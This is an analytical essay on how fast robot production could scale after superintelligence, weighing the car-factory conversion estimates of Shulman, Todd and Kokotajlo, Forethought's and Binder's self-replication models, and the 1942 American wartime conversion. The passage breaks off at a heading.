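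Tamay Besiroglu, co-founder of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, rejects the idea of an intelligence explosion. He told Patel that using the term is like calling the Industrial Revolution a "horsepower explosion". The comparison suggests that intelligence is only one of the things that would have to improve. If so, solving the machine-learning part of robotics might leave most of the work undone.

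Other critics question whether AGI will arrive by 2027. Kannegieter (2024) argues in Lawfare that the assumptions behind that date need more scrutiny. If AGI arrived later, the delay between it and capable robots would not necessarily be longer.

### One story among many

*Summary of Situational Awareness* describes the essay as "just one story of how things could play out", though a very plausible one. Such a story can show that a fast sequence of events is possible without any single step being absurd, and which claims the rest depend on. Aschenbrenner is unusually clear that his view of robots depends on robotics being mostly a software problem.

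Situational Awareness doesn't show how likely the whole sequence is. Suppose AGI by 2027, superintelligence soon afterwards, quick progress on robot control and a quick increase in production each have an 80% chance, given that the previous steps have happened. The chance of all four is then 41%. Aschenbrenner gives no probabilities for the robot steps, so it's unclear whether "a few years" is his median, an optimistic case or close to the longest delay he considers plausible. He says he doesn't expect more than that, which fits the last reading best.

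## Estimates of how many robots car factories could make

Estimates of how many capable robots the world could build within a few years of superintelligence usually start from the car industry, which already makes tens of millions of heavy machines a year. Carl Shulman, an independent researcher, set out the argument in a June 2023 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, and later writers have mostly added numbers to it.

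### Shulman's argument

Shulman assumes that an intelligence explosion has already happened and that AI can control robots extremely well. Robot bodies, and especially hands, would then be in short supply. Factories make only hundreds of thousands of industrial robots a year. He thinks robot hands are expensive partly because manufacturers make so few, and that they make so few because nobody has software that can use them properly.

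The car industry makes over 60 million cars a year and takes in more than $2 trillion, compared with tens of billions of dollars for the industrial robot industry. Shulman says that if carmakers produced the same mass of robots instead, they could make a billion human-sized robots a year. He doesn't show his working, but the figure is right if a car weighs 1,500 kg, a robot weighs 90 kg and no capacity is lost in the switch.

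He concedes that good robots cost somewhat more per kilogram than cars. He expects savings on wages to help make up the difference, because most of a factory's wage bill pays for knowledge and judgement, which AI would supply. People wearing headsets would do the manual work.

Shulman gives no date for the conversion. He says that American industry took several years to convert in the Second World War without superhuman managers, so he presumably expects this conversion to go faster. He also says that in less than a year the new robots would be doing more physical work than humans. That is believable if the year starts once the plants are running, since a billion robots working around the clock would work as many hours as about four billion people on 40-hour weeks. It is much less believable if the year includes the conversion.

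In the 80,000 Hours interview *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI* (2024), Shulman discusses what might limit such an expansion. He says companies like Tesla have grown by 30–50% a year even though they had to hire and train people, and AI would remove most of the training. The host, Rob Wiblin, objected that a fast-growing company can take workers and equipment from the rest of the economy, but the whole economy can't. Shulman replied that Tesla came to use a large share of the world's supply of its kind of batteries, so somebody had to build more battery factories. He thinks any bottleneck will be physical machines, such as the machine tools that make other machine tools. Car plants already have plenty of machines, but many of them may not be suitable for making robots.

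### Todd's arithmetic

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, turned the argument into an explicit estimate in January 2025. Todd, in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, multiplies the world's car output by the weight of a car, halves the result to allow for losses in the switch, and divides by the weight of a robot:

90 million cars × 1,500 kg × 50% ÷ 80 kg ≈ 840 million robots a year

The cars weigh 135 billion kg in total, and factories could make about nine robots in place of each one. Todd rounds the total up to a billion robots a year and says the industry might reach this rate in under five years. Forethought cites his estimates in *The Industrial Explosion*.

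The 50% is an assumption, and Todd asks readers who know about manufacturing to tell him how feasible the conversion would be. His estimate also agrees with Shulman's partly by coincidence, because the same formula gives only 560 million robots with Shulman's figure of 60 million cars.

The five-year figure is based on how car companies switched to making planes and tanks within a few years during the war. It doesn't come from the formula, which describes plants that have already been converted.

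Todd also gives a slow case, in which car factories can't be used and robot makers have to grow from their present size. He starts from 10,000 robots a year. Raising that to a billion takes about 17 doublings, or 17 years if output doubles every year, as Tesla's car production did in many years. He treats growth of 30% a year, which many large companies have sustained, as a lower bound. At that rate, reaching a billion would take 44 years.

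These estimates assume no help from AI. Todd guesses that superintelligence could make the expansion two to ten times faster than anything in history. That would cut the 17 years to between 20 months and eight and a half years, and the five years to between six months and two and a half years. This range is wide enough that the assumed speed-up affects the timeline as much as the choice between converting plants and building new ones.

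### Who would buy a billion robots?

Converting car factories would make sense only if the robots were cheap enough to use. Todd puts the price of a humanoid at about $100,000 and expects it to follow an *experience curve*, in which unit cost falls by a roughly fixed percentage each time production doubles. Solar panel prices fell by about 20% per doubling. At that rate, ten doublings, or a roughly thousandfold increase in production, would bring a robot's price down to 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 11% of the original, or a little over $10,000. Todd thinks the price could eventually fall to $1,000, because a humanoid needs only about a tenth of the materials in a car, but he doubles this to $2,000 in case the parts for fine movement stay expensive.

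The result depends heavily on the assumed 20% fall in cost per doubling. Todd says estimates for other industries run from 5% to 40%. At 5% the robot would still cost $60,000 after ten doublings, and at 40% it would cost $600.

A $10,000 robot that works day and night for three years costs about 40 cents an hour. Todd allows another third of the purchase price each year for maintenance, which roughly doubles the hourly cost, and three cents an hour for electricity. Running the AI might add $10 an hour at first, but he expects that cost to become negligible within six years as algorithms improve. The total would then be under $1 an hour, so he thinks demand could quickly reach a billion robots a year. He says this applies only to robots that can replace human workers. Clumsy ones would sell in smaller numbers, and a public backlash could keep robots out of many jobs.

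### Kokotajlo's reply

Kokotajlo replied to Todd in the LessWrong discussion *Once robots can do physical jobs...* He first imagines a world without superintelligence in which everyone believes humanoid robots are the key to winning a war. From a brief look at wartime data, he thinks combat aircraft production grew about tenfold in one or two years and then roughly doubled each year. He infers that robot production could grow tenfold a year, from 10,000 to a billion in five years.

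The pattern he describes would take much longer. If output grew tenfold a year for two years and then doubled annually, it would take 12 years to reach a billion. Todd noticed the problem too, remarking that five years of tenfold growth "sounds like a lot" and that the wartime economy didn't quite achieve it.

A more detailed report for the research organisation Epoch AI, *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), also points to slower growth. Denain and Rivière suppose that demand for robots surges at the end of 2027, when factories are making about 200,000 humanoids a year. With ordinary human managers and no robots building robots, they consider 5–10 million a year plausible by the end of 2030. Production would then grow about three- to fourfold a year, well short of tenfold.

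In Kokotajlo's second world, superintelligences run the whole process and governments waive red tape. He suggests that an AI could study two decades of data from companies such as Tesla, Ford and Boston Dynamics, and in a week produce a plan for refitting factories. Six months later the factories would be making a million slightly improved robots a year. He guesses that production would reach a billion robots a year within about a year of superintelligence, and he finds it easier to imagine things going faster than slower. He says he may be biased in the other direction and will "hand-wave and hope it cancels out".

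Raising output from a million robots a year to a billion a year in the remaining six months would require doubling it about every two and a half weeks. Kokotajlo outlines a plan for the first half of the year but not for the second.

His main evidence for the speed-up is that Elon Musk's SpaceX seems to move about five times faster than Blue Origin. He argues that superintelligence would outperform Musk by at least as much as Musk outperforms typical competitors. Todd agreed that a fivefold speed-up sounds plausible. But the comparison shows how much time a slow company wastes, and a fast company may have little wasted time left to cut.

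In the race ending of *AI 2027*, factories are making a million robots a month, or 12 million a year, 12 months after superintelligence. That is about an eightieth of the billion a year Kokotajlo guesses here for the same point.

The table shows how long each growth pattern would take, starting from 10,000 robots a year, and how a fivefold speed-up would change that time.

| Growth without superintelligence | To a million a month | To a billion a year | The same, five times faster |
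|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold every year | 3 years | 5 years | 7 months and 1 year |
| Tenfold for two years, then doubling | 5.6 years | 12 years | 13 months and 2.4 years |
| Doubling every year | 10 years | 17 years | 2 years and 3.3 years |

The middle row is close to the 12 months in AI 2027. So making a million robots a month requires the whole fivefold speed-up, but not Kokotajlo's most optimistic assumption about growth.

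### Is a kilogram of robot like a kilogram of car?

Several people in the LessWrong discussion objected to converting car production into robot production by weight. A humanoid has many more motors and joints per kilogram than a car, and each of them takes machine time to make. It also has to balance, so it needs lighter and more expensive materials. One commenter suggested assuming that robot materials need twice as much processing as car materials on average, and that some small parts need ten times as much.

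Todd agreed that he should have included the factor of two. He didn't think it changed the overall conclusion, because he meant his estimate to be right only to within an order of magnitude, and because many robots will be lighter than 100 kg or simpler than a humanoid.

Kokotajlo doubts that the gap between cars and humanoids is very large. Both contain batteries, chips, electric motors and sensors, and he thinks the tolerances are similar. He adds that car makers need a gigapress, an enormous and very expensive casting machine, and robot makers don't. This is a good reason to think that a robot factory would be easier to equip from scratch than a car factory, but it doesn't justify converting car output to robot output by weight, because a gigapress adds a lot to the weight of cars a plant can make and wouldn't help it make robots.

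A reader of Todd's newsletter thinks cars are the wrong comparison. He prefers surgical robots and the chambers used in chipmaking, which workers still build largely by hand, and he expects the move from laboratory to mass production to take 20 years. His estimate assumes a robot body with 240 independent movements, each of which has to be calibrated. That seems too many, at least for the first useful robots, since Denain and Rivière count only 20 to 40 gearboxes in a typical humanoid. His other point is harder to answer, which is that converting a car plant is only part of the job because the plant depends on networks of suppliers that fill whole regions, and it stops when one of them fails to deliver.

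Todd's own prices also suggest that his conversion by weight gives too many robots. He says a $10,000 robot would cost about as much to make as a car. An 80 kg robot would then cost $125 per kilogram and a 1,500 kg car about $7, so each kilogram of robot would take nearly 20 times as much spending on labour, parts and machinery. His 50% allowance covers a factor of two. The ratio would fall to about four if robots cost $2,000, but they would become that cheap only after the industry had made a great many expensive ones.

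If a robot costs as much to make as a car, a converted plant might make about one robot for each car it used to make, instead of nine. Denain and Rivière get a similar ratio by comparing output per square foot. Car plants make about 0.1 vehicles per square foot a year, and they estimate 0.09 for humanoids by taking the production target of RoboFab, a factory owned by the robot maker Agility, and reducing it by 40%. This is the only figure in the debate that comes from a humanoid factory, but it is weak evidence, because RoboFab currently makes at most a twentieth of its target and later factories may use their space better.

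### Cars that people still want

Another commenter pointed out that people would still want cars, and that cars would become more valuable as fewer were made. Todd replied that converting half of the plants would still give half a billion robots a year. The arithmetic is right, and owners might well convert that many plants if robots were profitable enough. Demand for cars matters more for how soon this would happen, because the first plants to convert would be the ones that are idle or least profitable, and converting each further plant would mean losing more valuable car sales.

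Converting a single plant needn't take long. Denain and Rivière report that American manufacturers can refit an assembly plant in six to ten months, and that Ford took eight to ten months to switch a plant in Louisville from petrol to electric vehicles. That plant made vehicles both before and after the switch, so converting one to make robots would probably take longer under the same managers.

### Working around the clock

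Todd's cost estimates assume that the robots hardly ever stop. A commenter who visits automated factories in Monterrey, Mexico, described flights there full of technicians going to service the machines. Todd replied that once robots were common, they would have as many repair shops as cars do, and he guessed that annual maintenance on a car costs less than 10% of its price.

The reply was that ordinary cars spend most of their time parked. An average American car covers 45,000 miles in three years. One that ran 20 hours a day would cover about a million in the same time, wear out two engines and three transmissions, and need 22 times as much maintenance. That would raise Todd's 10% to 220% of the purchase price every year. Todd conceded that his estimate of hardware costs might be too low by a factor of two.

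There would still be demand for robots even if maintenance cost the full 220%, because a $10,000 robot would then cost about $2.90 an hour, much less than a worker earns in a rich country. The greater difficulty is that repairs would use parts that could otherwise go into new robots. If half of the maintenance money went on parts and owners replaced each robot after three years, repairs in a fleet of constant size would use about three times as many parts as building new robots.

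Kokotajlo says a minimal robot worker might wear out after a year. That would limit the fleet to about 840 million robots, compared with 2.5 billion if each lasted three years, Todd's figure.

### Are today's robots good enough to copy?

Todd and Kokotajlo both start from production of about 10,000 humanoid robots a year. One commenter asked whether those robots should count, since they may be too clumsy to do the jobs that limit robot production. Humans might need more than a decade to reach the point of making 10,000 robots a year that are good enough.

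Kokotajlo answered that software has been the main obstacle. He says he is no expert, but thinks engineers have probably already built a very expensive prototype hand as dexterous as a human one. The first factory and construction robots could also be quite poor by human standards. They might need to stay plugged in, or do some jobs at half speed because of their fat fingers.

The best support for this view in the LessWrong discussion is a robot that students built from about $30,000 worth of parts. With a person operating it remotely, it can load laundry, empty a dishwasher, make a bed and cook a meal. Because a human supplies the intelligence, the demonstration shows that the hardware is good enough for a surprising range of housework. It doesn't show that the same arms could work at factory speed for a year without breaking.

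If the hardware isn't good enough, the delay depends on how the industry grows. If only 100 robots a year were worth copying, the slow case would need almost seven more doublings, which would take about seven years. Converting car plants doesn't depend on scaling up existing robot production, so it would be delayed only by the time needed to design and test a better robot.

### Changing the inputs

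The estimate is easy to recalculate with other assumptions.

| Assumption | Robots a year |
|---|---|
| Todd's inputs | 840 million |
| Robots weigh 60 kg instead of 80 kg | 1.1 billion |
| Half of the plants keep making cars | 420 million |
| Half of the plants keep making cars, and robot materials need twice the processing | 210 million |
| One robot replaces each car, in all plants | 90 million |
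| One robot replaces each car, in half of the plants | 45 million |

The estimate depends much more on how many robots replace each car than on the robot's weight or the share of plants converted. Todd's formula calculates that number from weight, which is probably the worst available measure. For existing car plants, 45 to 210 million robots a year seems a better guess than a billion.

The lower figure adds a fairly short delay if growth stays fast. Going from 45 million robots a year to 840 million would take about 15 months if production grew tenfold a year, four years if it doubled annually, and 11 years if it grew 30% a year. The car plants would already be full by then, so the industry would have to build new ones. Todd notes that Tesla can build one of its huge factories in about two years.

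Making a million robots a month, a much easier target, would take 1.4% of the world's car-making capacity using Todd's inputs, or 13% if one robot replaced each car. A shortage of floor space or assembly lines therefore wouldn't prevent the production rate in AI 2027, even on pessimistic assumptions about converting car factories. But a shortage of parts could, since Denain and Rivière estimate that today's gearbox makers could supply enough gearboxes for only about 500,000 humanoids a year.

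## Models of robots that build robots

Converted car plants might make tens of millions of robots a year. Making more would require new factories, and if robots build them, each batch of robots can help make a larger batch. *The Industrial Explosion*, written by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar for Forethought, estimates that the number of robots would at first double about once a year.

### Three stages

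In the first stage, AI systems direct human workers and physical output rises about tenfold within a few years. This figure combines three factors, some better supported than others. Davidson and Hadshar base the doubling of each worker's productivity on studies of mostly manual jobs, in which workers three standard deviations above the average produce 1.6 to 1.9 times as much as average workers. They base the threefold gain from better organisation on studies of firms, in which those two standard deviations above the average are 1.7 to 3.7 times as productive as average firms. They cite no study for the doubling of the manual workforce. With the low ends of both ranges and no new workers, output would rise only 2.7-fold.

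A commenter on the note told Forethought that metal and chemical plants already run day and night, so better instructions wouldn't raise their output much. He also doubted that the manual workforce could double, because manual workers already far outnumber office workers worldwide. Another commenter thought tenfold was too low for poor countries, where workers are much less productive. Davidson and Hadshar agreed that their numbers fit the United States better.

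In the second stage, robots and other machines replace the workers. Many factories make parts for machines that make parts for other machines, and together they can reproduce the whole system, although no single robot copies itself. Growth no longer depends on the number of people, so the natural measure of its speed is the doubling time. The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double, with people building them.

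The third stage is nanotechnology, in which tiny machines assemble things from very small pieces. Smaller objects are faster to build, so Davidson and Hadshar think doubling times could eventually fall to days or weeks. They acknowledge that AI might skip the robots and go straight to this stage.

### How long factories take to produce their own value

Davidson and Hadshar first calculate how long American manufacturers would need to produce new equipment worth as much as the equipment they use. In 2022 these manufacturers had $5.4 trillion of physical capital, such as buildings and machines. Their *value added* (sales minus the materials and services they bought) was $2.6 trillion.

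$5.4 trillion ÷ $2.6 trillion a year ≈ 2.1 years

The note lists both amounts in billions, which must be a slip, though it doesn't affect the ratio. American manufacturing employs nearly 13 million people, so $2.6 billion would be about $200 per worker.

Davidson and Hadshar then make three adjustments. The first is for construction time, because complex factories often take more than a year to build, which lengthens the doubling time. They think this matters little because determined companies have built very ambitious factories in less than a year. Tesla finished its Shanghai plant in 168 days, but that is close to the best anyone has done. In a growing robot economy, thousands of ordinary suppliers would have to build almost as fast.

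The calculation also leaves out wages, which are very roughly half the cost of producing capital. Davidson and Hadshar expect robots to cost less than workers, and expect the gains from running factories day and night to more than offset the remaining cost. Expecting such gains is reasonable for assembly plants, but less so for metal and chemical plants that already run around the clock.

The largest adjustment is for better management. They suppose that AI could shorten the doubling time by a factor of two to four, to a year or less. They get this factor by starting with a sixfold gain from better workers and better-run firms, then reducing it because new factories are hard to build quickly. The adjustment is a guess, and without it the doubling time stays at about two years.

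Simple division also ignores compounding. If new machines start making more machines as soon as they are ready, the same figures give a doubling time of 1.4 years instead of 2.1. If a tenth of the capital wears out each year, the doubling time rises to 1.8 years. A more serious problem is that manufacturers also make food and medicines, which don't help to build factories, and a robot economy would also need mines, power plants and transport.

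### How long a robot takes to pay for itself

The second calculation assumes that humanoid robots suddenly become available and can do any physical job. AI controls them as well as the most productive human workers control their own bodies. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot works three times as many hours and is twice as productive per hour as the average worker, so its work is worth $240,000 a year. Davidson and Hadshar assume it costs $100,000 to make.

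$100,000 ÷ $240,000 a year ≈ 0.42 years, or five months

They estimate that today's robots cost $30,000 to $150,000, which would put the answer between six weeks and seven and a half months.

They then raise it to one or two years. The main reason is that the price of a robot includes only a small part of the cost of the factory, which may go on making robots for ten years. If the number of factories has to double in one year, the robots must earn the factories' whole cost in that year, and this part of the price rises tenfold. Let *f* be the share of the $100,000 that pays for factories and machines, and *T* the doubling time in years. Then:

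$100,000 × (1 − *f* + 10*f*/*T*) = $240,000 × *T*

*T* is about 1.1 years if *f* is 20%, 1.6 years if *f* is 50%, and two years if *f* is 100%, meaning that factories and machines account for the entire price. So the range of one to two years is sound if ten years is the right lifetime.

Building quickly also costs more. A five-month doubling time would require building factories in weeks, which Davidson and Hadshar call a fiftyfold speed-up. They don't estimate the extra cost, but think it would be small if doubling took two years.

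Their last adjustment assumes that half the cost of making a robot pays for human thinking, so cheap AI would halve the doubling time, to a year or less. They give no evidence for that share. The wage is another weak point, because a robot's work is worth $240,000 a year only while labour is scarce. Once there are millions of robots, the wage will fall, and the doubling time will depend on how many hours of work it takes to build a robot and its share of the factories and mines.

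Davidson and Hadshar trust this method less than the first. The two methods agree, but that is weak support for either, since both reach an initial doubling time of about a year by assuming large savings from AI. Davidson and Hadshar use that figure in the body of the note, but the appendix ends with "a few years, rather than months or decades".

### Faster and faster doublings

With fixed technology, each doubling of the number of robots takes the same amount of time. But robots would probably become easier to make as more are produced (an experience curve), and once they are twice as easy to make, they multiply twice as fast. Davidson and Hadshar collected estimates of how many times production must double before the cost halves. The estimates are 1 to 2.5 doublings for hardware, 2 to 10 for energy, and 3 for the whole economy. Davidson and Hadshar expect robots to need between one and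 five.

Suppose the doubling time starts at one year and halves after every three doublings.

| Doubling time | Time for three doublings | Total time so far | Robots, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3 years | 3 years | 8 times |
| 6 months | 1.5 years | 4.5 years | 64 times |
| 3 months | 0.75 years | 5.25 years | 512 times |
| 1.5 months | 0.375 years | 5.6 years | 4,096 times |

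With a constant doubling time of one year, there would be only about 38 times as many robots after 5.25 years. The periods 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + … add up to six years, so the number of robots would become infinite by then. It would become infinite after two years if the cost halved with every doubling, and after ten years if the cost took five doublings to halve.

Davidson and Hadshar think energy would eventually limit the number of robots. If robots could use 5% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth, and each needed 100 watts like a human body, there could be 100 trillion of them. That is a billion times the 100,000 humanoids they start with, or about 30 doublings. With costs halving every three doublings, the last doublings would take a few hours each. In their fastest case, they would take less than a second each, which shows how far they have extrapolated the curve.

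Davidson and Hadshar apply this curve only to robots, and warn that factories or infrastructure might improve more slowly. The world already has many power plants and mines, so these have fewer doublings ahead of them. They think world energy use could rise by three to four orders of magnitude, which is only 10 to 13 doublings. If power plants followed the same curve, their doubling time would fall to between two and a half and five weeks, rather than hours.

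Davidson still expects very fast growth. In the 2026 Forethought podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, he and Will MacAskill discuss the case for weekly doubling times and the limits natural resources might set. They keep the three stages but rename the second "autonomous replicators" and the third "atomically precise manufacturing".

### Car factories, insects and algae

*AI 2027* uses simpler comparisons. The human economy doubles about every 20 years, and the fastest-growing countries have doubled theirs in under ten. The report's estimate that the robot economy would double in about a year is based partly on how quickly a car factory makes its own weight in cars. Plants and insects can double in weeks, and the report suggests that robots might eventually do the same. Its most extreme example is an engineered alga that doubles twice a day and covers the oceans in two months.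 In the scenario, economic growth becomes about 30 times faster within a few years, which would cut a doubling time of 20 years to about eight months.

The car factory is a weak comparison because it makes cars, not presses, robot arms or buildings. It also buys most of its parts, so other companies produce much of the weight it ships.

Insects get even more outside help, since they eat material that other organisms have already assembled. Another commenter on Forethought's note estimated that an animal needs only about 1 megajoule to build a kilogram of body, while industry needs about 100 because it has to extract metals from rock. Industrial machines handle 1 to 10 watts per kilogram, so they would need four months to three years to process enough energy to replace themselves. Davidson and Hadshar replied that duckweed makes its own food from sunlight and still doubles in days. The commenter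 answered that duckweed is hardly more than a floating leaf, takes carbon from the air, and doesn't have to smelt anything. Biology shows that fast copying is physically possible, but it is weak evidence of how fast the first robot factories could copy themselves.

### When the clock starts

Both of Forethought's calculations begin once AI can control robots as well as people control their bodies, so they leave out the time needed to learn robot control and to design a good body. They also assume that AI is only about as good as top human experts, that regulations cause no delay, and that the economy reinvests everything it produces. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledged in the discussion that today's economy reinvests only about 20%, and that at this rate the doublings would take five times as long.

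Davidson and Hadshar expect that making millions of humanoid robots would take years, even after someone develops a perfect one. In AI 2027's race ending, production reaches a million robots a month within 12 months of superintelligence. Yet Kokotajlo and his co-authors say they basically agree with the "Industrial Explosion" section of a Forethought report, probably *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, since Davidson and Hadshar's note came out a month after AI 2027. One commenter guessed that the note implied a pace two to four times slower than the scenario's. Davidson and Hadshar replied that the two views didn't seem far apart, but their main chart has no dates, so the gap is hard to measure.

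Annual doublings would be too slow to produce AI 2027's first million robots a month. Denain and Rivière start from 200,000 humanoids a year at the end of 2027, and reaching 12 million a year from there takes about six doublings. That would take six years at one doubling a year, or four and a half if the doublings speed up as in the table. To reach that rate in 12 months, companies would have to convert existing factories and use a lot of human labour. Davidson and Hadshar allow for this, since they say the need to build new factories becomes a constraint only when the existing ones can't make any more robots.

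The one-year doubling time matters more once production reaches a million robots a month. Growing from there to a billion a year would take about 6.4 years if the doubling time stayed constant, or 4.6 years with the same acceleration.

### Counting every industry

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), by Damon Binder, improves the calculation by including the mines and power plants. Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, uses the American government's *input-output tables*, which record what each of about 400 industries buys from the others. He combines them with data on each industry's equipment and how quickly it wears out. From these he calculates the fastest rate at which all the industries could grow together if they reinvested everything and machines did all the work. He holds technology fixed and assumes no superintelligence.

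The series *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives a central estimate of 0.788 a year for the growth rate, which means a doubling time of ln 2 ÷ 0.788 ≈ 0.88 years, or about 11 months. The estimate is sensitive to several of the assumptions.

| Assumption | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| Central estimate, with factories running as hard as in a national emergency | 11 months |
| People consume half of what the economy produces | 20 months |
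| Solar panels, batteries and nuclear power replace fossil fuels | closer to two years than one |
| Robots and computing cost ten times as much, and factories keep today's hours | just over two years |
| Companies adopt faster production methods | four to eight months |

The last row comes from a later part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, where Binder assumes that companies can build cheaper equipment that wears out sooner and can use methods that need more labour, because robots would make labour cheap.

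The result agrees with Forethought's and is much better supported because it includes the suppliers. But it applies to an economy that already consists mostly of heavy industry, whereas today's economy makes too many consumer goods and too few machine tools. Binder therefore models the transition separately and finds that total production would take several years to double. Electricity generation would double in about four years and again in another two. Robot production would go from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years.

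That last estimate is the most useful for the robot lag. It suggests that human-level AI with present technology could reach production of a million robots a month in a few years. For AI 2027's 12-month timeline to hold, superintelligence would have to make the transition several times faster.

Some readers doubt chip factories could keep up. One argued that the factories are so complex and slow to build that even huge spending might not double production every year. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the equipment such an economy needs, and that the industry can make up for long delays by starting more factories earlier. He conceded that his categories might be too broad to reveal a chip shortage. He also assumes that AI needs about as much computing power as a human brain, and says a requirement a thousand times higher could slow growth a lot.

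### Mines and energy

The most detailed objection to Forethought's note came from a commenter who said that robots can't make factories "out of thin air". Before a new mine can supply materials, companies usually spend more than a decade exploring the deposit and establishing that mining it would be profitable, then almost two years on planning and permits and 2.6 years on construction. Davidson and Hadshar replied that bureaucracy might account for much of this time, and that robots could work day and night. They added that a three-year construction time doesn't imply a three-year doubling time, because robots could build eight times as many mines in each three-year cycle as in the one before.

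That is correct once growth is under way, but for the first three years the robot economy would have to rely on existing mines. At a million 80 kg robots a month, a year's output would weigh about 960,000 tonnes, which is 0.7% of the weight of the cars the world makes in a year. New factories would need far more material than the robots, but a shortage of ore is still unlikely to delay the first million a month.

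Mines matter more after several doublings. Binder estimates that mining is only about 1% of output, so the economy could afford much more expensive ore. Oil is scarcer, and he calculates that building enough equipment for an economy four times as large would use up most of the remaining reserves. At one doubling a year this would take two years, so the switch to other energy sources would have to start early.

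One commenter noted that a solar panel takes one to four years to generate the energy used to make it, and argued that a solar-powered factory couldn't copy itself any faster. If the energy is continuously reinvested in making more panels, though, the minimum doubling time is about 70% of the energy payback time, or eight months for the best panels. Batteries and the rest of the factory would lengthen it. Another reader replied that better technology could shorten the payback time to days. That may be possible, but the first robot factories would have to use the panels available at the time or burn gas.

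### Economists' objections

Most economists expect much slower growth. The Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu estimates that AI will add about 1% to American GDP over ten years. Binder replies that this estimate in effect freezes AI at its 2023 abilities. He thinks economists who forecast slow growth are really predicting that machines won't take over all the work, which is a claim about technology. He has a point, but his own model doesn't show that machines will do so. A reader who reposted Moorhouse's 2026 interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, similarly objected that Binder shows an industrial explosion is possible but says very little about how likely it is.

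Two of the usual objections are weak when applied to physical production. One is that services only humans can provide will become relatively expensive and hold down GDP, but a shortage of services such as babysitting doesn't prevent anyone from building robots. The other is that new ideas are getting harder to find, but the economy in Binder's model can grow without them by making more of the machines it already has.

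Tasks that machines can't do are a harder problem. Binder argues that if people still have to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it ran out of workers, because people whose tasks had been automated could move to the remaining ones. At one doubling a year, that would take more than four years. But the workers would have to be in the right places with the right skills, and a factory stops as soon as one essential job is unfilled.

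Demand for so much output is also uncertain. One commenter on Binder's series asked who would buy a car every other day. Another replied that demand from governments in an arms race would have no such limit. Binder expects countries and companies to reinvest most of their output for fear of falling behind. The fast doubling times therefore depend on rivalry as well as technology, much like the special economic zones in AI 2027.

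Finally, people usually take a long time to adopt new technology. Binder thinks this would delay an industrial explosion but not prevent it, and that a few more years are a "rounding error" when nobody knows whether AGI will come in 2030 or 2050. That may be true for the date of the explosion, but the robot lag starts only when the AI arrives, and a few more years would triple or quadruple the 12 months in AI 2027.

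## The conversion of American car plants in 1942

The 12-month lag in AI 2027 depends on converting existing factories much faster than the United States did in the Second World War. Historians have measured how long many steps of the wartime conversion took.

### Rearmament before Pearl Harbor

In 1938 American companies made fewer than 4,000 aircraft, largely by hand. According to *Expansion of Aircraft Production*, a chapter of the official history of the Army Air Forces, the first big orders came from Britain and France. Both countries also paid for new factory space, which may have brought forward the peak of American production by as much as a year. Floor space in aircraft, engine and propeller plants grew from 9.5 million square feet at the start of 1939 to 25.5 million two years later.

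In May 1940 President Roosevelt called for 50,000 planes a year, and Henry Ford announced that he could make 1,000 a day. Congress then provided money for 4,000 planes. Seven weeks later the War Department had signed contracts for only 33 of them, because manufacturers wanted better terms on profits and on writing off the cost of new factories. They feared that a short emergency would leave them with plants nobody needed. Congress changed the rules in October, and the government eventually paid for 89% of the $3.84 billion spent on aircraft plants between 1940 and 1945.

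Car companies were just as reluctant, because they were enjoying their best years since 1929 and none wanted to give up sales while its competitors kept theirs. In October 1940 William Knudsen, the General Motors president who was organising defence production for the government, asked them only for parts for 12,000 bombers.

### The Reuther plan

Walter Reuther, a leader of the United Automobile Workers union, wanted much more. In a December 1940 radio speech, he argued that the car industry used only half of its capacity over the year and could adapt the other half to make planes (Reuther 1940, *Speeches; Aircraft Production*). The Auckland Star (1940) reported the target as 500 fighters a day, or about 150,000 a year, after six months of preparation.

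Reuther's reasoning resembles Todd's estimate of a billion robots a year. The Auckland Star's *Plan Too Ambitious?* (1941) reported that defence experts called Reuther's plan impractical because machine tools and aluminium were scarce and the government needed some of the car plants for other work. A press critic, in an article included in *Debate; Reuther Plan*, called the target ridiculous because Detroit lacked some of the essential tools and skills.

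The two sides also disagreed about what share of the industry's machine tools could make munitions. Car companies said 10–15%, while unions and toolmakers said 50%. By June 1942 about 66% were doing war work, so the companies had been far too pessimistic. But war work included making military trucks, which needed little or no conversion, and motor vehicles and their parts made up more than half of the industry's munitions in 1941. The 66% therefore doesn't show how many of the tools could make aircraft parts, a harder task that more closely resembles making robots.

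The United States never came close to making 150,000 planes a year. In its best month, March 1944, it made 9,113, an annual rate of almost 110,000, though many of these were much bigger than fighters. Reuther was also wrong to think the country could carry out such a large programme without making fewer cars.

### The end of car production

The government had dropped the Reuther plan by the end of January 1941. In May it ordered a 20% cut in car production from August, and before the cut took effect the companies stockpiled steel and made more cars than ever. The government did not stop production of passenger cars and light trucks entirely until the end of January 1942, after the December attack on Pearl Harbor. That March, Reuther and C. E. Wilson, by then president of General Motors, were still arguing in public about whether the industry was converting as fast as it could, as *Debate;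 Reuther Plan* (1942) records. By June the companies had finished most of the conversion.

The next chapter of the official history, *The Production Record*, gives the number of aircraft that the military accepted each year.

| Year | Military aircraft | Combat aircraft | Airframe weight, million pounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 6,086 | 2,986 | 25 |
| 1941 | 19,433 | 9,258 | 90 |
| 1942 | 47,836 | 24,864 | 315 |
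| 1943 | 85,898 | 54,077 | 759 |
| 1944 | 96,318 | 74,135 | 1,101 |
| 1945, to August | 46,001 | 37,496 | 580 |

Combat aircraft production grew about eightfold from 1940 to 1942, then roughly doubled in 1943 and rose by 37% in 1944. Kokotajlo's recollection of tenfold growth in one or two years is therefore about right for two years and much too high for one. The slowdown in 1944 was partly deliberate, because the military needed fewer planes.

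Production of a single type of aircraft could grow much faster than the industry's total output. American companies made 61 heavy bombers in 1940 and 2,576 in 1942, a 42-fold increase. Robot production would also start from a small base, so in its first two years it may grow faster than the aircraft industry as a whole did.

### Willow Run

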